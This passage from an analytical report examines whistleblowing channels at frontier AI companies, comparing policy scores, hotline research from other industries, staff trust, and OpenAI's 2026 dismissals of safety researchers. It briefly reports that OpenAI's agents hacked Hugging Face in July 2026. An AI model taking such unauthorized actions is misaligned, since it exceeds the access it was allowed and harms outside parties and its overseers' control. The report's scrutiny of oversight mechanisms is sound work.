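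The second category closely follows the wording of SB 53, which had been in force for about five months when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence. Meta's answer does not show that it broke the law, because its existing channel may already comply. But unless Meta adds an exception, the planned procedure would send every report to the executive in charge of AI, including reports about that executive's decisions.

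Meta has also kept enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. Under an emergency arbitration ruling, she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. The Future of Life Institute judged that this and other efforts to suppress dissent undermined Meta's reasonable score for its written policy.

#### xAI

xAI has disclosed much less. It told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had a policy, kept it private, and allowed anonymous reports without specifying any technical measures to protect the reporter. Of the five kinds of concern listed in the survey, xAI said its policy explicitly covered only violations of law. A breach of xAI's safety framework that broke no law would therefore not clearly qualify. The company set no deadlines for replying to reporters, and said that its policy did not explicitly prohibit any of the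 listed forms of retaliation, such as dismissal and demotion. xAI did not answer the 2026 survey, so it may have improved the policy since.

#### Microsoft

The Future of Life Institute mentions Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as examples of large companies that are open about their internal reporting systems, including by publishing annual statistics. None of the nine companies graded in its index, which does not include Microsoft, does as much. But company-wide totals would be of limited use for judging AI safety reports. Microsoft has a very large workforce, and a handful of reports about skipped model tests would be hard to detect among thousands of complaints about expenses or managers unless the company counted them separately.

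#### How much the scores mean

The scores partly reflect where the evidence came from. In the 2025 survey, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all said that they broadly protected staff who take concerns outside the company, for example to regulators or journalists. OpenAI's written explanation of its answer, however, mentions only agencies that enforce the law, not journalists. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave Google 10 points for protecting public disclosures, OpenAI 5 and Anthropic 0. The scores probably differ because the institute used different sources. It lists the survey as its source for Google and the published policies as its sources for the other two.

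A company can lose points by publishing its policy, because reviewers can then see what is missing. Google's near-tie with Anthropic is therefore weak evidence that their channels are equally good.

Some of the index's zeros are also doubtful. OpenAI received 0 for two-way anonymous communication, although its policy allows it to send questions to anonymous reporters through the Integrity Line. The index is more reliable as a record of what companies have disclosed than as a ranking of how well they handle reports.

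### Evidence from other industries

Other industries have used reporting hotlines for decades, and researchers have studied whether the lines work, what a high or low number of reports means, and how investigators treat anonymous allegations.

#### Testing the hotlines

For *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School tested the hotlines of nearly 250 companies by contacting them with inquiries about possible misconduct. About 20% had basic faults that got in the way of reporting, such as wrong or disconnected phone numbers and email addresses that bounced messages.

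This design avoids the main weakness of surveys, because Soltes did not have to rely on companies' own accounts of how their systems worked. He could observe how companies responded to an inquiry, but not whether they would have investigated a real case well. A company with a detailed, well-written policy may still have a phone line that nobody has checked. OpenAI and Anthropic both use specialist vendors, which should make a broken line less likely.

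#### Report volume, lawsuits and fines

Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020) examines whether a large number of reports is a bad sign, using NAVEX data on nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits, as AIWI also notes in its campaign. Companies whose use of the system was one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements over three years.

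The study found a correlation, which a third factor could explain. A well-run company may encourage staff to speak up and also do less that gets it sued, even if the reports themselves prevent nothing. The findings are still strong evidence against the common assumption that a company with few reports must be behaving well. AIWI also warns that a low number of reports is not necessarily good.

Stubben and Welch also found that companies upheld secondhand reports about 48% more often than firsthand ones, possibly because many firsthand reports are about personal disputes, which are hard to prove. This matters for AI developers because many employees will hear about a skipped test from a colleague. A company that dismissed such reports as gossip could miss some of its best leads. SB 53's stricter test for protection from retaliation may also discourage employees from making secondhand reports.

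#### Industry surveys

NAVEX publishes the largest regular benchmark of hotline reports. Its 2025 edition covers more than two million reports made in 2024, and the median organization received 1.57 reports for every 100 employees. At that rate, a developer with 4,000 employees would receive about 63 a year. Complaints about workplace conduct make up the largest category, so a general hotline such as OpenAI's could receive many reports without any being about AI safety.

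The benchmark probably overstates how much the average organization's staff report. It covers only NAVEX customers that received at least ten reports in the year, which excludes any company whose employees never used the hotline.

It is also little help in estimating how many reports a narrow channel should receive. Suppose one report in every 100 was about a breach of a company's AI safety policy. The developer with 4,000 employees would then expect about 0.6 such reports a year, and if they arrived at random, it would have a 53% chance of receiving none. Anthropic's answer to METR covered only one part of one policy, so a count of zero was likely even if its staff used the channel as much as employees elsewhere do.

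Another vendor, EQS, whose software OpenAI uses, surveyed more than 1,200 companies. According to AIWI, a third of those that had lost money through misconduct had uncovered more than 80% of the damage through their reporting channels. But a company can count only the damage it has found. If it found $1 million in losses, $900,000 of that through a hotline, and missed another $9 million, it would report 90% when the true share was 9%. EQS also has a commercial interest in the result.

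#### How investigators treat anonymous allegations

Anonymity can make an allegation less persuasive. In *Chief Audit Executives' Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations* (2012), Cynthia Guthrie, Carolyn Strand Norman and Jacob Rose gave senior internal auditors a hypothetical allegation and varied whether the reporter was anonymous. The auditors found the anonymous version less credible. The researchers controlled the rest of the case, so weaker evidence from anonymous reporters could not explain the lower rating.

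NAVEX has repeatedly found that companies uphold a smaller share of anonymous reports than of named ones. Investigators may take anonymous reports less seriously, but anonymous reporters may also leave out details to protect themselves or fail to answer follow-up questions. Figures from real hotlines cannot separate these explanations. The experiment isolates the first, but it measured opinions about an imaginary case, and an auditor who doubts a real report may still investigate it properly.

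### Applying the evidence to AI developers

The findings about how reporting works should apply to AI companies with little change. A developer's form can break as easily as a bank's, and its staff can be just as unaware of it. A low number of reports is as ambiguous as elsewhere, and perhaps more so, because fewer people know about any particular problem.

The findings about outcomes are harder to apply to frontier AI developers. Stubben and Welch could compare companies because lawsuits and fines are common and have a dollar value. The harms that frontier safety policies are meant to prevent are rare, and a company can skip a test many times without visible consequences, so researchers could wait years and still not know whether developers with busier channels were safer. They would have to study earlier signs, such as missed evaluations, corrected reports and safeguards that failed in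 use.

It is also harder to tell which reports were right. An auditor can usually check a false expense claim against a receipt, but there may be no document that settles whether a model is too dangerous to release. Counting such a warning as "unsubstantiated" would be misleading if senior staff merely disagreed with it. A developer that publishes the share of reports it upheld should therefore count allegations of broken rules separately from disagreements about risk.

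The shortage of people who can assess these disagreements especially affects anonymous reporters. When a named specialist says that an evaluation was badly designed, an investigator can take that person's experience into account. An anonymous reporter cannot rely on their reputation, and explaining their expertise would help to identify them. The investigator may also need advice from one of the company's few other specialists, who could have designed the evaluation or could recognize who wrote the report. The credibility penalty that Guthrie and her colleagues found could therefore be larger for a technical judgment at an AI developer than for an accounting fraud.

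It should matter much less when the allegation concerns a simple fact, such as whether a required test took place. Anonymous channels at AI companies will therefore probably work best for reports of missed tests, late documents and false statements, and worst for warnings that a decision is unwise.

A developer could learn more about its own channel by repeating and extending Soltes's test. An outside reviewer could file a fictitious anonymous report about a missing evaluation, with the agreement of one or two directors but without warning the staff who handle reports. The reviewer could record how long the company took to reply, whether the report reached someone who understood it, and whether anyone tried to identify the author. The test would take some of the investigators' time, and the company would have to stop it before anyone was accused. But it would produce evidence even in a year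 with no real reports. Anthropic could include it in the outside review of RSP compliance that it already commissions about once a year.

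## Whether staff trust the channels

A fictitious report could test how a company handles complaints, but not whether an employee with a real complaint would file it. That depends partly on whether staff know the channel exists, and partly on four beliefs that people tend to lump together as trust:

- **Anonymity:** the company will not find out who wrote the report.
- **Fair investigation:** the people who look into the report will be competent and will have no stake in the outcome.
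- **Protection from retaliation:** if the company does identify the reporter, it will not harm them.
- **Prospect of change:** if the report is right, the company will act on it.

Employees who are sure they will stay anonymous have less need to trust the company's promises about retaliation, and those who are sure the company will treat them decently may not mind giving their names. But employees who expect the company to ignore a report have little reason to file it, even if filing it is safe.

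### Surveys and interviews

There is very little direct evidence on whether staff trust these channels. No frontier developer appears to have published a survey of its staff's trust in its channel, and outsiders have not produced reliable figures.

AIWI wrote in 2025 that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their companies' whistleblowing policies. It based this on interviews with current and former employees and contractors of frontier companies, and on an anonymous survey of insiders. AIWI concluded from the interviews that a large share of insiders, across several companies, did not know about or did not understand their internal reporting systems. It also found that staff suspected a report would achieve nothing, or would be a trap that made their working lives harder.

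AIWI does not state how many people it interviewed or surveyed for these findings, what it asked them, or what share gave each answer. The precision of the findings depends heavily on the sample size. If AIWI had interviewed ten randomly chosen employees and six did not know the policy, the 95% confidence interval for the share among all staff would be 26% to 88%. With 120 out of 200, it would be about 53% to 67%. The people AIWI spoke to were also probably not a random sample, because insiders who are unhappy with their employer have more reason to talk to an organization that supports whistleblowers.

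The claim is also becoming outdated, because AIWI made it when OpenAI was the only major developer that had published a policy. Anthropic has since published its own, and SB 53 now requires developers to notify covered employees of their rights. Awareness may have improved as a result, but notifying employees about a process does not make them trust it.

AIWI published two quotations from its survey. One respondent felt poorly informed about the company's procedures and uncomfortable asking about them. The other expected official reporting to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination." This doubt about protection from retaliation is hard for a company to allay. OpenAI's definition of retaliation excludes honest feedback and performance management, the forms that subtle consequences would likely take.

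A former insider at an unnamed company told AIWI that managers automatically learned who had taken part in training on internal whistleblowing. If this single account is accurate, employees there could attract attention just by finding out how to report. A company could easily avoid this by giving the training to everyone, so that attendance wouldn't single anyone out.

#### A survey without published results

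AIWI has since opened a more careful survey, developed with Coventry University. AIWI asks employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta what concerns they could raise, what stops people from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and which channels are available. To keep out impostors, it also asks about trivial details that only employees would know, and it removes contradictory responses. AIWI promised to publish a report, but no results appear to be public as of early December 2026.

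The results will have limits. Participation is voluntary, and staff can skip any question, including the one about their employer. AIWI also says it will not compare companies. The results may therefore show distrust across the industry without showing whether OpenAI's staff trust the Integrity Line.

The survey also depends on respondents' trust in its anonymity. AIWI promises that it collects no metadata, but says on the same page that it looks for fakes by monitoring metadata on how people complete the survey. Both statements could be true if the first is about respondents' devices and connections, but a cautious employee might still hesitate to take part.

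AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign for published policies, although AIWI had offered to help the company. The Information also reported the letter. Koch declined to name the company, so it is unclear which company's staff have reason to worry. The letter is evidence of one management's attitude to outside scrutiny, but only indirect evidence of how that company would treat someone who reported noncompliance.

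#### Studies of AI workers in general

The only percentages come from a weak source, a survey by the marketing firm Movchan Agency that Mousicos (2026) reported in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*. In the survey, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% cited fear of losing equity.

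The survey was not specific to frontier developers, and its question counted a worry about a chatbot's accuracy the same as a worry about a dangerous model. It also measured silence in meetings, where everyone can see who is talking. Anonymous channels are meant for employees who are afraid to object in front of a manager, so the 82% could reflect demand for such channels as easily as distrust in them.

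The reasons people gave concern retaliation. Even if a company promises not to take away a reporter's equity, it cannot promise that other companies will hire the reporter later, so anonymity is the only real protection an internal channel can offer against blacklisting.

Interviews with AI engineers gave broadly similar results. In the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI*, lead researcher Alessia Vlasceanu said the engineers she interviewed understood and cared about ethical problems, but worked in organizations where "raising concerns costs you professionally." Her study uses the term "compliance theatre" for organizations that signal a commitment to ethics but don't consistently act on it. These findings are relevant both to whether staff fear retaliation and to whether they expect reporting to change anything. But like the survey, the study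 covers AI engineers in general, and interviews are better at explaining how such pressure works than at measuring how common it is.

Even staff who trust a channel completely might stay silent. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) cites research in which people were more likely to behave dishonestly as a group when they shared a reward. It suggests that a model release or a rise in the company's value could be such a reward. An engineer with valuable equity might keep quiet about a skipped test because a report could delay the launch and cost everyone on the team money. The evidence comes from experiments in other settings, and the paper applies it to what staff tell outside reviewers. But the same incentive would apply to internal reports, and better anonymity would not remove it.

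Staff had safety concerns when the channels opened. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, March 2024) described a government-commissioned report whose co-author called the level of concern among workers "difficult to overstate." The remark was about how worried staff were about safety, not what they thought of any procedure for reporting it.

### Testimony about Anthropic's channel

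The most favorable testimony comes from the Anthropic employee who explained the company's reporting process in a public forum in 2024. The employee said they would post a concern about RSP compliance in an internal chat channel, usually one open to all staff, rather than use the formal process. They were very confident that Anthropic would welcome even serious reports made that way.

This is good evidence that one employee trusted Anthropic to hear concerns fairly and not to retaliate. It is much weaker evidence about the anonymous channel, which the employee had never used and did not expect to need. The employee may also have been unusually trusting, since people who distrust their employer are less likely to discuss its reporting process in public, where colleagues might recognize them.

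Others in the discussion were more doubtful, especially about complaints concerning Dario Amodei, which could go only to the RSO or to his sister Daniela. One commenter asked whether anyone could criticize either sibling and get a fair hearing from someone with the power to act. Another argued that people should assume a chief executive has effectively chosen the board members unless there is evidence otherwise.

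These doubts were about whether investigations would be fair. They do not appear to have come from Anthropic staff, since one commenter wrote about what they would want *if* they worked there. They are evidence that informed outsiders found the design unconvincing, but not that the people who might use it distrust it.

The employee conceded that contacting Daniela Amodei about her brother might be uncomfortable, but expected both of them to respond fairly. The employee also pointed out that executives answer to the board, and that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust would soon appoint most of the board's members. The employee knew the executives and trusted them personally, while the commenters could judge only the formal arrangements. The formal arrangements matter more for a reporting channel, because the people most likely to need it do not know the executives or have lost confidence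 in them.

### The dismissals at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI dismissed four people in 2026 in circumstances that could affect how its staff view reporting. In each case the company denied that safety concerns were the reason.

#### The safety executive

In January, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies the accusation.

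Sayidali and colleagues, including Koch, argue that almost nobody can prove that such a dismissal was retaliation, and that remaining staff draw a lesson from this. Their argument does not depend on whose account is true. An employee considering a report has to estimate the risk, usually without access to the personnel file. Some colleagues will have believed the company and others the executive, and only those who believed the executive have a reason to trust OpenAI less.

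The case concerns protection from retaliation. The executive raised her objections under her own name, and there appears to be no public report that she used the Integrity Line. The case therefore provides no evidence about whether OpenAI protects the identities of anonymous reporters.

#### The three safety researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. A week later they published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and each gave a short account on social media. The table combines the letter with reporting from Huo and from Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

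| Researcher | Relevant work | The reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator, in the Hugging Face investigation | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Wang | Program manager on the safety team | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, and IT did not remove it when she asked |
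| Balesni | The Hugging Face investigation, and work with other companies on keeping AI reasoning readable to monitors | He spoke too much to outside safety organizations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |

In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that Wang opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. They also say that Balesni kept his managers informed, coordinated his work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. All three deny leaking information for a news article about OpenAI's models. Korbak said separately that the company put nothing in writing.

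OpenAI has consistently given the same general reason for the dismissals but almost no specifics. The company said in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident. It told Huo that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandled information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also shared an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

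Outsiders cannot tell which of these accounts is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without exposing confidential information or its former employees' personal details, and the researchers cannot rebut allegations that the company has not specified. Both accounts could be partly right, since someone can break an information-security rule while doing safety work in good faith.

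Early commentary often described the three dismissed staff as whistleblowers. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who pointed out that California law does not protect disclosures to private outside groups. He declined to judge whether the dismissals were right until more was known.

##### Whether they used a formal channel

Neither the researchers' letter nor the news coverage of the dispute mentions any of the three using the Integrity Line. Some of them may still have used it, since people who report anonymously may not want to reveal it later. But no public evidence suggests that OpenAI dismissed them for reporting through a formal channel. Their own accounts describe ordinary working contacts with managers, executives, board members and METR.

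After losing their jobs, they sent the letter directly to the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group, to which OpenAI's Compliance team can escalate safety concerns, and to the Mission Advisory Council. They then published it. OpenAI's reporting policy does not list former US employees among the people it covers, so we can infer little about what they thought of the Integrity Line from their decision to write directly.

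##### What the case could do to trust

Korbak and colleagues' main warning was that their former coworkers at OpenAI were now afraid to raise safety concerns or disagree openly, though they could do both until the dismissals. Wang wrote on social media: "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next."

The first half of that account is favorable to OpenAI. Three people with strong reasons to criticize the company described its earlier culture as open, which suggests that many safety staff had trusted it not to punish disagreement. The evidence for the second half is weaker, because it rests on what the researchers had gathered about the mood inside a company they no longer worked for, and nobody has published a survey from before and after the dismissals.

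If the chilling effect is real, a moderate loss of confidence could triple the risk that a widely known breach goes unreported. By the previous section's formula, if 20 people know of a breach and fear cuts each one's chance of reporting it from 10% to 5%, the chance that nobody reports it rises from 12% to 36%.

However, fear of speaking openly might also push people toward the anonymous channel if they trust its anonymity, which the October dismissals did not test. Other events may have weakened that trust. OpenAI removed its explicit ban on seeking out people who report anonymously in January 2026, and The Information reported the following month that the company was using AI to look for leakers.

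The case is more about fair investigation than the coverage suggested. The researchers wrote that colleagues were circulating an allegation about a board-level memo, but nobody had raised the allegation with them, so they had no chance to answer it. Mishandling restricted data is Misconduct under OpenAI's policy, and the teams that typically investigate Misconduct also handle Misconduct reports from the Integrity Line. It is not known which team investigated the three. But if employees think those teams reach conclusions without hearing from the people involved, they may doubt that their own reports would get careful treatment.

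Unclear rules could also damage trust. Korbak and colleagues complained that staff would have to guess where the line was if behavior that was normal one month could lead to dismissal the next. An employee deciding whether to attach a test log to a report faces a similar problem, because the policy does not expressly exempt files sent through the Integrity Line. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups, and the research leader strongly agreed with their recommendations in the memo. A short written rule on working with outside groups and attaching files to reports would help employees more than general assurances that the company welcomes concerns.

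The timing of the dismissals made the company's assurances harder to believe. Koch and his co-authors point out that two days earlier, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord that included a commitment to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. They see a contradiction in promising to share information with evaluators and then dismissing people for allegedly doing so. OpenAI could answer that an authorized exchange with an auditor is different from an unauthorized one, and it says it still intends to bring evaluators in.

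### Resignations and public letters

Many AI company staff made their views public in 2026. In July, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems, according to Huo. Korbak and colleagues counted 394 signers from OpenAI. A researcher at Anthropic resigned and issued dire warnings about the technology, partly because of the hack. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) described employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google joining public campaigns to influence policy. In October, News Radio 830 KHVH's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) covered an essay by David Robinson, who had left OpenAI and wanted AI safety measures closer to those of the nuclear industry.

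Employees go public for several reasons, only some of which involve internal channels, so going public does not always show distrust of those channels. An employee may have filed a report and got nowhere, or may have expected to. But the employee may also want something no compliance team could deliver, such as a new law, or may want to persuade the public.

The July letter belongs mostly in the last category. Its signers asked for an industry-wide slowdown. That is not an allegation of noncompliance, and an Anthropic employee could not have achieved it by writing to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The same is true of Robinson's proposal for nuclear-style standards. His criticism of OpenAI's culture is more relevant, because someone who thinks the culture is broken probably doubts that a report would change much. Neither his departure nor the Anthropic resignation is known to have followed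 an unsuccessful report through a formal channel.

The Transformer article, whose author has worked extensively with whistleblowers, reports that most of them first raised their concerns informally and that almost all then tried an official channel without success. They trusted a channel enough to try it, and only afterwards lost confidence that anything would change. This observation is not specific to AI and, like the SEC figures on internal reporting, leaves out people whose company fixed the problem.

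A report does not prove that its author trusted the channel. In 30 whistleblower cases from other industries, fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act on the report were each present in 40–80% of cases, yet all of the whistleblowers came forward. Only 13% did so anonymously, although whistleblowers who stay anonymous are harder to find and study.

The July letter allows a rough comparison with 2024, when all four signers of the Right to Warn letter who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Two years later, 394 OpenAI employees signed the July letter, which urged the AI industry to slow down. If most of them signed by name, that suggests much less fear of retaliation for this kind of speech, at least before the October dismissals. But some AI executives had also called for a slowdown, and a company can hardly dismiss that many people for signing a petition,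 while an employee who accuses a manager of skipping a safety test may be the only one to do so.
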